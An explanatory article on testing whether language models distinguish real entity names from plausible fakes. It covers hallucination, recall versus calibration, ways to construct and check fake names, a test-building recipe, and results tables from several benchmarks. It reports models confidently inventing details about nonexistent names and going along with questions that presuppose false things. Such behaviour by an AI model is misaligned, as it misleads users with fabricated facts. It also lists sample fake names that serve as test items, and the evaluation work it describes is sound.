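# Judging whether a language model knows a name: telling real entities from plausible fakes

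## The title game and what it tests

In the title game, a player sees encyclopedia-style titles and has to say which belong to real articles and which are made up. People play it for fun, as in NPR's *Wikiweirdia* (2015), a round of the US public-radio quiz *Ask Me Another*. Each question gave two contestants three titles, two from Wikipedia and one invented by the quiz's writers. The first contestant to ring in tried to pick the fake, and after a wrong answer the opponent could choose from the remaining two.

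The transcript from NPR (2015) starts with a sample question that gives three Wikipedia titles, one of them fake: a list of animals with fraudulent diplomas, a list of famous German cats, and a list of fictional bears. The list of cats is the fake, but nothing in the wording shows it. Germany has presumably had some famous cats, and a list of them would be no odder than many lists that Wikipedia does have, while the list of diplomas sounds like a comedy writer's invention. In the later rounds, "exploding head syndrome" and "lists of lists of lists" turned out to be real, and "punchable face" and "fake whistling" did not. One contestant rang in first on all six questions and found the fake twice, which is the average for guessing at random among three titles, though six questions are far too few to conclude anything about the contestant. How sensible a title sounds is poor evidence that it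 is real, and having come across the subject before helps much more.

That makes the game a natural test for a language model, a program that produces text and can describe a festival that never took place as smoothly as one that did. The most interesting titles are names of entities, which are particular things such as a person, place, work, event, species or organisation. A fake name is made to look like the name of an entity but doesn't refer to anything real.

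### The model as player and as quizmaster

A language model can play this game too. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of how to alter what a model believes, required a set of names that its models already sorted correctly. The 156 names that the researchers compiled were either real, such as Marie Curie and Mount Everest, fictional, such as Sherlock Holmes and Narnia, or invented, such as Rhaela Durcett and the Dornwick Plateau, for which web searches had found no match. For each name, they averaged the probability that the model assigned to "real" over several wordings of the question and several sets of standing instructions, then checked whether the average fell on the correct side of one half. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, sorted 151 of the 156 names correctly, and Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, sorted all of them correctly.

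Many of those names were easy. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses harder fakes, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", made by recombining parts of real names. Six fairly small models treated the fakes as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the named thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what the name meant.

The roles can also be reversed, so that the model writes the titles and people judge whether they are real. This has happened outside of games. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and at least one edition of *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that a freelance writer had produced partly with AI. Only five of its 15 books were real, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). Isabel Allende never wrote *Tidewater Dreams*, which the list described as her first venture into climate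 fiction. Readers then asked their libraries for the invented books, according to 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books*, and librarians had to work out whether the books existed. The browser game *Dead Reference* sets a similar task with ten academic citations, five real and five fabricated by AI, and the player presses a key to judge each one.

*Tidewater Dreams* is a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement by a language model. For names, it is more useful to widen the definition slightly to include fluent statements that are true but not based on anything the model knows. For example, a model that has no idea of somebody's birthday and answers "September 10" will be right about once in 365 tries, and under the wider definition even the correct answer is a hallucination.

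Models can both invent the fakes and judge them. *DataDignity* (2026), a study of how to trace a model's output back to its training data, generates Wikipedia-style articles about things that do not exist. To avoid describing something real by accident, it gives each generated title to a model and asks for one word, "Yes" if the topic exists and "No" if it is made up. This uses the title game as a filter, but an obscure real topic that was missing from the judging model's training data will pass through as a fake.

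### Why a well-formed name costs so little

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which only continues text. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant that replies to users. This produces a chat model. Nearly all the language models the public uses are chat models.

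OpenAI points out that pretraining text has no labels for true and false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. It can still learn spelling from them because spelling follows patterns, and large models rarely misspell words. A pet's birthday follows no such pattern, so a model can't work it out from the birthdays of other pets. The research paper of the same title, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the stronger claim that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

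The form of a name follows a pattern, as spelling does. Music competitions tend to have names like "Geneva International Music Competition", and a model that has processed a few hundred of them can produce another. Whether a competition with that name ever took place is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday, because it depends on whether somebody founded one. So a model can get the form right every time and still have no information about whether the competition is real.

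Plausible names are so easy to produce that it doesn't take a language model. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, used a program to combine Latin roots and endings for a set of 200 invented bacteria. Some of the names are silly ("Crimson Horizon"), but *Luminaricella splendens* obeys every rule of bacterial naming. Language models also invent plausible names without being asked to. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a write-up of a lecture, gives the example of asking what "PGGB" stands for. One candidate answer from Claude Sonnet 4 was "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which fits the initials and combines words that go together, although no such bureau exists.

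A chat model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that the name is unknown. A base model given the words "The Dornwick Plateau is" will most likely describe a plateau, since that is how such a text usually continues. Whether a chat model abstains instead depends a good deal on how its developers scored "I don't know" in post-training, and that scoring is a large part of why models keep inventing names.

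### Three senses of knowing a name

Saying that a model "knows" the Geneva International Music Competition can mean three things. The weakest is recognition, where the model treats the name as one it has seen before, even if it can't produce any facts about it. A stronger sense is recall, where the model can produce a correct fact about the entity. The third is appropriate confidence, where the model is sure when it can recall and unsure when it can't. The title game tests recognition directly but barely tests the other two.

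A model can recognise a name without recalling anything about the person. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. It answered when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it didn't know. When the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, recognition can be enough to switch off its tendency to decline, and it then makes something up. In the title game, the model would rightly score a point for calling such a name real, even though it would go on to hallucinate details about the person.

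Recall needs a separate test, which Li and Shi (2026) provide in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 entities, supplying a short description such as a person's job and field. Another model judged the answers and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed from the description. Li and Shi call this measure recognition, but it is recall in the terms used here. Invented people and artifacts scored 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented research papers scored 0.06, because models can sometimes guess a paper's contents from a descriptive title. Some real people scored not much higher than the fakes. Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, meaning that about one model in eight could say anything specific about them.

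A model may fail to recall a fact that it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot retrieve. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark, yet recall failures remained common, especially for rarely mentioned facts. Letting the model reason at length before it answers recovers some of them. Recall therefore depends on the conditions of the test, and a model that cannot answer one question about an entity may still have stored facts about it.

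For recall without fitting confidence, take two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI gives these figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini recall about the same amount. But o4-mini answers almost every question, so getting a response from it is almost no evidence that it could recall the answer. About a quarter of its answers are right, compared with nearly half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's. Ranking the models only by their number of right answers still puts o4-mini slightly ahead.

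The table shows readiness to answer rather than stated confidence, which a model can give as a number. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Calibration does not require much knowledge. OpenAI's example is a small model that knows no Māori and can simply reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little Māori has to work out how far to trust what it knows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025) argues that post-training can spoil calibration when it penalises saying "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

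The evidence is mixed on whether models can judge what they know. Li and Shi showed models pairs of names and asked which they recognised better. The pooled replies ranked the entities much as the recall test had (a rank correlation of about 0.83). But each model's own ranking followed how widely the whole panel knew a name (a correlation of about 0.6), and was essentially unrelated to that model's own record on entities it demonstrably knew. When asked about their own memory, models seem to report how well known a name is in general.

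Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*. They trained small models on the diaries of invented people, each with one to eight entries, then asked for all of one diarist's entries. An answer counted only if it reproduced every entry correctly and added nothing. Smaller models produced an apparently random number of entries, while larger ones, given enough training data, produced the right number. These models had been trained on questions of exactly this kind, so the result shows that a model can learn to track how much information it has stored, but not that a chat model does so for a name a user types in.

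### Two ways to be wrong

A player who judges titles one at a time can make two errors: accepting a fake title (a false alarm) or rejecting a real one. Either error is easy to avoid on its own. A player who calls every title fake never raises a false alarm, but rejects every real title.

This matters when interpreting results such as Jung and Gonen's, whose main measure is how often a model answers as if a fake were real. Among their six main models, that rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B. Some of the difference may reflect ability to spot fakes, but part of it is reluctance to answer, because the models that abstained most on fakes also tended to abstain more on real names. Separating the two requires testing models on real names as well as fakes, and scoring wrongly accepted fakes and wrongly refused real names together.

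The radio quiz avoided the problem by including exactly one fake in each question, so a contestant could not do well just by being generally trusting or suspicious. When a user asks a chat model about a single name, the model has no similar guarantee about whether that name is real.

### Why an encyclopedia, and what its list leaves open

Encyclopedia titles make good test material. English Wikipedia alone has millions of articles, so a tester never needs to reuse a name. The titles range from famous names to obscure entities that the training text rarely mentions, and the obscure ones make the test difficult. Wikipedia also publishes how many people read each page, which is a rough guide to how well known a title is. Anyone can check an answer by looking for the title in the list of articles.

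A thing can exist without having an article. When "Batman songs" came up in the radio quiz, the contestant protested that there are Batman songs, and Jonathan Coulton, who was reading out the questions, did not dispute it, but there was no article with that title. Most things in the world have no article, and neither do most of the entities that Li and Shi tested, many of which the models could describe well. It would be unfair to mark a model wrong for calling such a name real. Sherlock Holmes, on the other hand, has an article but never lived. "Is there an article with this title?" and "Is this real?" can therefore have different answers, and a tester has to decide which to ask.

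A title alone may also not identify a single work. The newspaper reading list credited Brit Bennett with a novel called *Hurricane Season*. Bennett wrote no such book, but Book and Film Globe's *These Aren't the Books You're Looking For* notes that Fernanda Melchor wrote a novel with that title. A model that calls the title real is therefore correct about the title, even though the book on the list doesn't exist.

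Looking up a name can be hard outside an encyclopedia. In *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano reports that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT now generates about 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of these questions cite published works that do not exist, and some cite unique documents, such as a single letter in an archive. Staff take much longer to check the unique documents because there is no complete list of them.

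## Choosing real titles and making convincing fakes

The real titles should be chosen first, because the fakes have to match them. Most Wikipedia articles are about things that few people write about, so drawing titles at random gives mostly obscure entities, while picking them from memory gives mostly famous ones. A better method is to group the titles by familiarity and draw equally from each group.

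### Bands of familiarity

What matters is how often the training text mentioned an entity. Developers seldom publish that text, so testers use substitutes, all of them flawed.

Page views measure how much people read about a subject, which can differ from how much they write about it. A village can gain a hundred thousand views in the week after a landslide, even though a model trained a year earlier learned from text that hardly mentions it. Averaging views over several years removes most of these spikes.

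The number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity is steadier and quick to look up. But it distinguishes poorly between little-known titles, because huge numbers of them tie at one or two editions. It also misleads for some types of entity, such as species and villages, because automated programs have written millions of articles on them for the Swedish and Cebuano editions. An obscure beetle can therefore have articles in more editions than a fairly well-known festival.

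Counting a name's mentions in a training corpus is the closest measure of how often a model saw that name in training. Jung and Gonen counted exact matches in Dolma, an open collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They classed names with at least 500 matches as common and those with no more than 15 as rare. This is a direct count for OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma, and an estimate for any other model. Exact matching misses mentions that shorten or rephrase the name, and it counts other things that share the name, so a search for the band Boston also counts the city. Some types of entity also have few common names. Jung and Gonen found 100 rare elections for their comparison but only 23 common ones, presumably because people seldom write out an election's full name.

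Another option is to choose real titles by how well linked their pages are. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ranked Wikipedia pages by harmonic centrality. A page's harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/d over all other pages, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other page to this one, so a page scores high if readers can reach it from other pages in a few clicks. They split the ranking into ten bands and wrote questions about 500 pages from each. All 13 models they tested answered more questions correctly in the well-linked bands, which is decent evidence that centrality tracks what models learn.

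Search engines give a rougher count. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) looked up 3,884 real bacterial species on Google. The number of results ranged from 118 million for *Escherichia coli* to four for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.70 with GPT-4's ratings of its own knowledge, but only 0.36 with GPT-4o-mini's.

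A tester who can search an open corpus should probably group titles by how often the corpus mentions them and use page views as a check. If the two measures disagree widely on a title, it is often an ambiguous name, and the tester can drop it.

### Building fakes from parts of real names

The easiest way to make a fake is to recombine parts of real names, as Jung and Gonen did for *PhantomBench*. They collected 300,000 events from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and grouped them into categories such as festivals, elections and accidents. A program replaced numbers with placeholders, so that events held every few years would not dominate the counts, then counted sequences of two and three words within each category. Frequent sequences, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in", became frames, and rarer words and sequences, such as "Wagner" or "Intelligent Human", became fillers.

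The program then joined the frames and fillers. If a frame began or ended with a preposition or an article, the program put a filler at that end, as in "Battle for Wagner". Otherwise, it added a filler to each side of the frame with a probability of 30%. It repeated this until it had used every frame 20 times.

The main giveaway is that the program combines words without regard to their meaning. Some of its fakes are excellent, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Octave of Florian". But "Hama Battle of Fort" is not English, and "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" puts a swimming, cycling and running race into a shooting contest. Reused frames are a subtler giveaway. If "Battle for" appears in 20 fakes and one real title, a player who sees the whole list can learn to distrust that frame.

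Jung and Gonen made fake technical terms in two other ways, which also work for names. The first, blending, joins the front of one word to the back of another. Their program cut words where a common prefix or suffix begins or ends, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule". The second alters part of a known term. The program replaced half of the term's words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

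A blended word is usually new to the model, so a player can catch nearly all blends by rejecting any title that contains an unfamiliar word. Blends are more convincing where the real names are also invented words. For example, "Airsicol" and "Clutterine", both from *PhantomBench*, could pass for real drug names.

Changing one word of a real title has the opposite weakness, because the original is still recognizable. A model may take the fake for a typo and answer about the real title. Jung and Gonen counted such answers as abstentions when the model pointed out the likely mix-up. In a yes-or-no game, the model can't point out the mix-up, so a "yes" may only mean that it read the fake as the real title.

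After generating candidates, Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, using four styles of capitalisation, and discarded any that appeared. This left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. The filter is sensible, but it removes good fakes more often than bad ones, because a natural-sounding combination is more likely to occur somewhere in trillions of words than a garbled one such as "Hama Battle of Fort".

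Two fluent English speakers then rated a sample on a five-point scale, without being a large enough panel to settle much:

| Rated quality | Fake entities | Rare real entities | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| Specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 |

Specificity is how far a name picks out something in particular, unlike a vague phrase such as "purple vegetable". Jung and Gonen describe fake and rare real entities as comparably plausible. That is generous, since the fakes scored more than half a point lower and the sample had only 60 entities. The gap in specificity is clearer. Invented terms scored slightly higher for plausibility than rare real terms (3.89 against 3.50), but the two raters' agreement on that question was barely above chance.

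Low specificity matters because a vague name can work as a description. "Delta Air train crash" is not the name of any known event, but it could describe any accident involving the airline and a train. When Jung and Gonen asked Mistral 7B where it happened, the model generated a disclaimer that it knew of no famous crash by that name, followed by a description of a collision of an airport shuttle train.

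### Names that a model invents

A tester can also ask a language model to make up a bookshop or a storm, which avoids most of the grammatical errors. Bang and colleagues made fakes both ways, which allows a rough comparison.

Their mixed names swap words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, with 2,000 fakes for each, including the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. They checked the species against a taxonomic database of over 145,000 records and the medicines against a list of 250,000. Their model-generated names cover businesses, events and product brands, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and they discarded any name that a web search found. They then asked about each fake using questions that assumed it existed, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?", and counted how often a model answered as if it were real.

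All 13 models, now old, fell for mixed names more often than for generated ones. The average rates were about 58% and 24%. (A sentence in the paper's discussion has it the other way round, but the figures for every single model go this way.) It would be easy to conclude that recombined names are simply better fakes. The breakdown by subject makes that doubtful:

| Model | Mixed medicines | Mixed animals | Mixed plants | Mixed bacteria | Generated names |
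|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 11% | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9% | 11% | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11% | 62% | 76% | 94% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 68% | 82% | 91% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 93% | 99% | 97% | 78% |

GPT-4o accepted fake bacteria about four times as often as fake medicines, although the same method produced both. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B accepted the mixed medicines slightly less often than the generated names. Much of the difference between 58% and 24% therefore comes from the kind of thing the names refer to. A Latin species name in ordinary text nearly always belongs to a real species, and a model that has learned this will tend to accept any well-formed one. Comparing the two methods properly would require using both to make fakes of the same type.

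Refusal policies can distort such figures too. The two Gemma models in the test scored 0% on fake medicines because they refused to give information about any medicine, real or not.

Which model invents the names also matters. Mistral Nemo accepted about 75% of the names it had made up, fewer than it accepted from two other models, but names from Llama 3.1 405B were harder for both GPT-4o and Llama itself. Bang and colleagues therefore rotated three models, with two inventing names and the third combining them. They also set the fakes in cities and countries that books mention rarely, sometimes or often. Models accepted the fakes set in places mentioned sometimes most often. Bang and colleagues suggest that models have enough information about famous places to detect that something is missing, and can recognize that they have little information about obscure ones.

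When a model is simply asked for creative names, its fakes tend to be easy to spot, because real festivals and bookshops often have dull names. Giving the model a real name to replace helps. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, and had ChatGPT replace the subject of each with a plausible invention. They checked the results by hand and called the new set FakeQAMPARI. For example, a prompt for 25 manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami, a real artist, became one for 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura". Only the name changes, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from the name.

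Ivgi and colleagues gave these prompts to Pythia, a family of small base models that differ only in size. None ever abstained. Models with under a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) filled about 15% of the list with invented works and mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented over 30%. The prompts required a list of 25 and left a base model little else to do, so the results are better evidence of how models fail than of whether they could have spotted the fake. The example also shows that even a careful fake can be close to a real name. Arina Tanemura is a well-known manga artist, and a model that lists her works has mixed up two names rather than made up an artist's career.

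A tester can also sample titles from a base model by prompting it with a few dozen real titles of one type and letting it continue the list. Because the model imitates the list, its titles are suitably dull rather than inventive. Many of them will be real titles that the model has memorised, so this method needs the strictest checking. The remaining fakes tend to be too typical, because the model produces mostly probable titles and real lists contain more oddities. A tester should also avoid using the base version of a model they plan to test, since the fakes would be titles that the tested model is already likely to generate.

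### Two hundred microbes

Helmholtz HZI deliberately varied how realistic its invented bacteria names are, using four groups of 50. The first group joins English words ("Blue Apple"), the second joins Latin words (*Corpus magnum*), the third attaches an invented species name to a real genus (*Escherichia phantasmus*), and the fourth attaches a real species name to an invented genus (*Pseudobacterium coli*).

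Münch and colleagues, who made the set, asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each microbe as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if they did not recognise it. Any rating other than "NA" is a false claim of knowledge, and 33.6% of the answers were such claims. GPT-5-nano made them for 0.5% of the names and Llama 3.2 3B for 92%. If only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge are counted, the highest rate for any model is about 65%.

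Münch and colleagues chart the answers for each group of names but state no overall rate for any group, so their totals only partly show how claims of knowledge change as the names get more realistic. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly for 16 names. Even if all 16 were English word pairs, it claimed to know something about at least 34 of the 50 microbes with names like "Blue Apple", so it often failed even on absurd names. GPT-5-nano made only one mistake, so realism could have had almost no effect on its results. Realism could make a large difference only for models between these extremes, and the totals do not show how large that difference is.

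It is also unclear whether the four groups form a single scale of realism. Helmholtz HZI presents the last group as the most realistic, but *Mycobacterium ferrum*, from the third, contains a genus that any microbiologist knows, while *Temporibacter coli*, from the fourth, does not. Microbiologists would have to be asked which names look more real. The mixed bacteria in *HalluLens* would probably seem more realistic than either, since both halves of their names come from real species.

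The scoring on the project's website is lenient. It awards three points for "NA" and two for a claim of limited knowledge, so a model that claims limited knowledge of all 200 invented items gets two-thirds of the maximum score.

### How fakes fail

Some fakes turn out to exist. *PhantomBench* includes "levamisole dermatitis" as a fake, but levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor could well use the phrase. Storyhouse, a made-up bookshop in Hong Kong, shares its name with a real theatre and library in Chester, England. An exact search misses names that people write differently, and a corpus that ends in 2023, as Dolma does, misses anything founded since. Personal names are the hardest to fake, because almost any believable one belongs to somebody. Jung and Gonen left people out, though for privacy.

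Checking that an invented name isn't real is far easier where an official register exists. A bacterial name becomes valid through publication and registration, so Helmholtz HZI could compare its invented names with the registers and be nearly certain that none were real. Festivals have no register, so a tester can only say that a thorough search found nothing.

Other fakes fail because they sound made up. A model can reject "Crimson Horizon" as a bacterium just by knowing what bacterial names look like, even if it doesn't know a single species. *Escherichia phantasmus* is less obvious, but anyone who knows a little Latin can see that the name suggests a phantom. Fakes like these make a model appear better at telling real from fake than it is.

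Publishing a fake name also spoils it for later tests. *Luminaricella splendens* now appears on a public web page that says it is invented. A later model trained on that page may reject the name because of that statement. If a model is instead trained on a data file that lists the name without the explanation, it may treat the name as familiar and accept it. Either way, the result no longer shows how the model handles a name it has never seen. Bang and colleagues deal with this by generating new names for each round of testing, and found that the ranking of the models stayed the same across three sets. Jung and Gonen likewise designed their program so that others can generate new fakes.

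### A recipe for 400 titles

The following procedure gives 200 real and 200 fake names. These numbers are just a reasonable choice. A tester with a narrower interest should change the types of names.

1. **Choose the types.** Take festivals, battles, museums, railway stations, lakes, bridges, prizes and plant species. Their names usually have several words and leave room for a proper noun, so most of the methods above work on them. Leave out people, for the reason just given, and novels, because different books share titles.

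2. **Draw the real names.** Count exact mentions in an open corpus and make five bands: 1–15, 16–99, 100–499, 500–4,999, and 5,000 or more. Draw five names for each type in each band, which makes 8 × 5 × 5 = 200. Remove ambiguous names, and anything newer than the training data of the oldest model in the test. If a type has too few famous members, replace the type.

3. **Make too many fakes.** Each real name needs one fake partner of the same type. Generate about ten candidates per partner, 2,000 in all, because most will fail the checks. For every five fakes, aim for two recombined names, one real name with a word altered, one name invented by a chat model and one sampled from a base model. In the lowest band, replace one of the recombined names with a blend. This gives 72 recombined names, 40 from each of the next three methods and 8 blends. Use models that will not take the test, and never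 alter a name that is itself among the 200 real ones.

4. **Match each pair.** Require the same number of words, a length within about 15%, and the same style of capitals and punctuation. Then compare the rarest word in each name, and accept the pair if one occurs in the corpus no more than twice as often as the other. This last condition matters more than it may seem. Every mention of a name contains all its words, so a real name with 5,000 mentions cannot contain a word with fewer. A fake with a rare word in it would stand out among the famous names at once. For the same reason, keep a blend only if the blended word already occurs somewhere in the corpus, perhaps as a surname.

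For example, the Hamburg International Short Film Festival is real, and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" is a fake from *PhantomBench*. Both names have five words, with 41 and 37 characters, so they pass on length. Whether they pass on word frequency depends on the counts for the rarest word in each name, probably "Hamburg" and "Screams".

5. **Try to find the fakes.** Search the corpus in several capitalisations, then Wikipedia's titles and redirects, Wikidata's names in all languages, the open web and any specialist register. Try other word orders and likely translations too. Discard a fake if anything of the right type turns up.

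6. **Test for giveaways.** Train a simple classifier to separate real from fake using only letter patterns, length and word frequencies, and test it on names held back from its training. Keep the two members of a pair on the same side of that split. A classifier that guesses at random on 400 names will usually score between 45% and 55%, so a higher score means that the fakes have a detectable sound. Ask a few people to rate specificity as well, since a classifier of this sort will not notice a triathlon at a shooting championship.

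7. **Keep the list private.** Publish the method and the program, and make a new batch for the next round. Before reusing an old fake, search for it again.

With 200 fakes, a false-alarm rate of 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish models that differ substantially. Each band has only 40 real names, so a hit rate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. A tester who mainly wants to compare neighbouring bands should draw several times as many real names.

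## Putting the question to the model

How the tester asks about the names can change the result a great deal. Jung and Gonen asked GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, whether each of about a thousand fake technical terms was real, and it accepted 4.1% of them. When they asked what the same terms meant, it explained 54.8% of them as if they were real. Either number alone would give a badly misleading picture of the model.

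### One fake name, four questions

"Dock Hill miners' strike" is a fake from *PhantomBench*. The table shows four ways of asking about it, with examples of passing and failing answers. The choice question also needs a real title of the same type, and the Leadville miners' strike (Colorado, 1896–97) is a good match.

| Form | Question | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Did the Dock Hill miners' strike really happen? | "No", or "I know of no such strike" | "Yes" |
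| Choice | Which strike really happened, Dock Hill or Leadville? | Leadville, whichever title comes first | Dock Hill, in either order |
| Open request | What was the Dock Hill miners' strike? | "I don't know of a strike by that name" | "A strike by coal miners over pay" |
| Presupposing question | How did the Dock Hill miners' strike end? | "I can't confirm that this strike happened" | "The miners won a small raise", or "Few records of how it ended survive" |

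The answer about missing records is easy to mark wrongly because it treats only the strike's ending as unknown and assumes that the strike happened.

The direct question is closest to the title game, and a simple program can score the answers. It measures whether a model will call a name real when the question suggests it might be fake. Users seldom ask that way, so a low rate of accepted fakes is weak evidence of how the model responds when somebody mentions the name in passing. Jung and Gonen's direct questions include both "Is 'X' a real event?" and "Have you heard of 'X'?". The right answer to both is "no" for a fake, but a model that has never seen an obscure real name can truthfully answer "no" to the second without knowing the answer to the first. A tester who includes real names should therefore choose one wording. Some models, including Gemma 2, also lean towards "yes" under some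 wordings.

Asking the model to choose between a real title and a fake one largely removes that problem, because it has to reject one of them. This tests which title is more familiar to the model, and can detect recognition too faint to produce a "yes". But it is weak evidence about ordinary use, because a model could choose the real title in nearly every pair and still accept most of the fakes when it sees them alone. The result also depends on the pairing, since almost any model will choose a world-famous strike over Dock Hill.

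Models also tend to favour particular answer positions or letters, as Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. The remedy is to ask twice, with the titles swapped, and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that guesses independently each time then scores 25%, and one that always picks the first title scores zero.

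An open request shows what a user would receive, but someone has to judge the answers. Jung and Gonen used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. On 120 answers, its verdicts agreed with those of four people about as well as the people agreed with one another. Jung and Gonen defined abstention broadly, so the models look better than they would under a stricter rule. They counted admitting ignorance, suggesting a typo, asking for context and guessing at a meaning from the parts of the name. Some answers that avoided the question but treated the fake as real, like the one about missing records, were also counted as abstentions.

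A presupposing question, such as "How did the strike end?" about an invented strike, takes the existence of the thing for granted. It measures whether the model will correct a user's mistake, which is different from recognizing a name. A model that explains how the strike ended might still have said "no" if asked directly whether the strike happened, so its explanation doesn't show that it was unable to tell that the name was fake.

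In all four forms, the tester should turn off web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because it finds nothing under the fake name. That is good for the user, but the test then measures the search engine as much as the model.

### What presupposition changes

Jung and Gonen asked six core models about every name in *PhantomBench*. They asked whether the thing existed, what it meant, when it happened or began, and where. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the fake as real:

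| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

Every model did worse on questions about meaning than on questions about existence, and the average error rate roughly doubled. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to invent information when the question presupposes that the thing exists.

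That explanation is probably right but incomplete. "When did X take place?" presupposes X's existence at least as strongly as "What does X mean?" does. Yet the five models other than Gemma 3 accepted an average of 10.2% of the fakes when asked whether they existed and supplied dates for 11.1%, which is almost the same. Llama 3.1 8B supplied a date for only 1.4% of the fakes, even though it accepted 10% when asked whether they existed.

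Models also seem to invent more when the question allows more freedom. A model can put together a meaning from the words in a name, whereas a date has to be specific. Jung and Gonen suggest something similar about questions on a term's origin, uses and related concepts, which also drew more invention than questions on dates and places. A model can decline to give a date for something it treats as real, so a low rate of invented dates is not clear evidence that it recognized the fake.

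The effect was large for festivals. When asked whether the fake festivals existed, Qwen 3 8B said yes for 2.1% of them, but it gave a location for 34.1%. Festival names often contain a place, which may make a question about location easy to answer by repeating part of the name.

Jung and Gonen tested further models on smaller sets of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. Gemma 3 is included here for comparison:

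| Model | Terms, existence | Terms, meaning | Entities, existence | Entities, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 4.7 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 15.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 28.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It treated fake terms much as GPT-OSS did, rejecting nearly all of them when asked directly but explaining a third of them when asked what they meant. With fake entities, it accepted 29% when asked directly, and asking what they meant made no difference, so going along with the user can't explain its failure on those names.

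### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models know more, but they don't always accept fewer fakes. When Jung and Gonen asked Qwen 3 models what the fake entities were, the share of answers that treated them as real fell from 31.0% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 9.9% for the one with 14 billion, then rose to 23.5% for the largest, with 32 billion.

The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted nearly the same share of fake entities when asked directly whether they existed, 7.4% and 8.0%. But when asked where the entities were, which assumes they exist, the smaller model gave a location for 3.7% of the fakes and the larger one for 36.2%. Size itself may not be the cause, because developers may also post-train models of different sizes differently.

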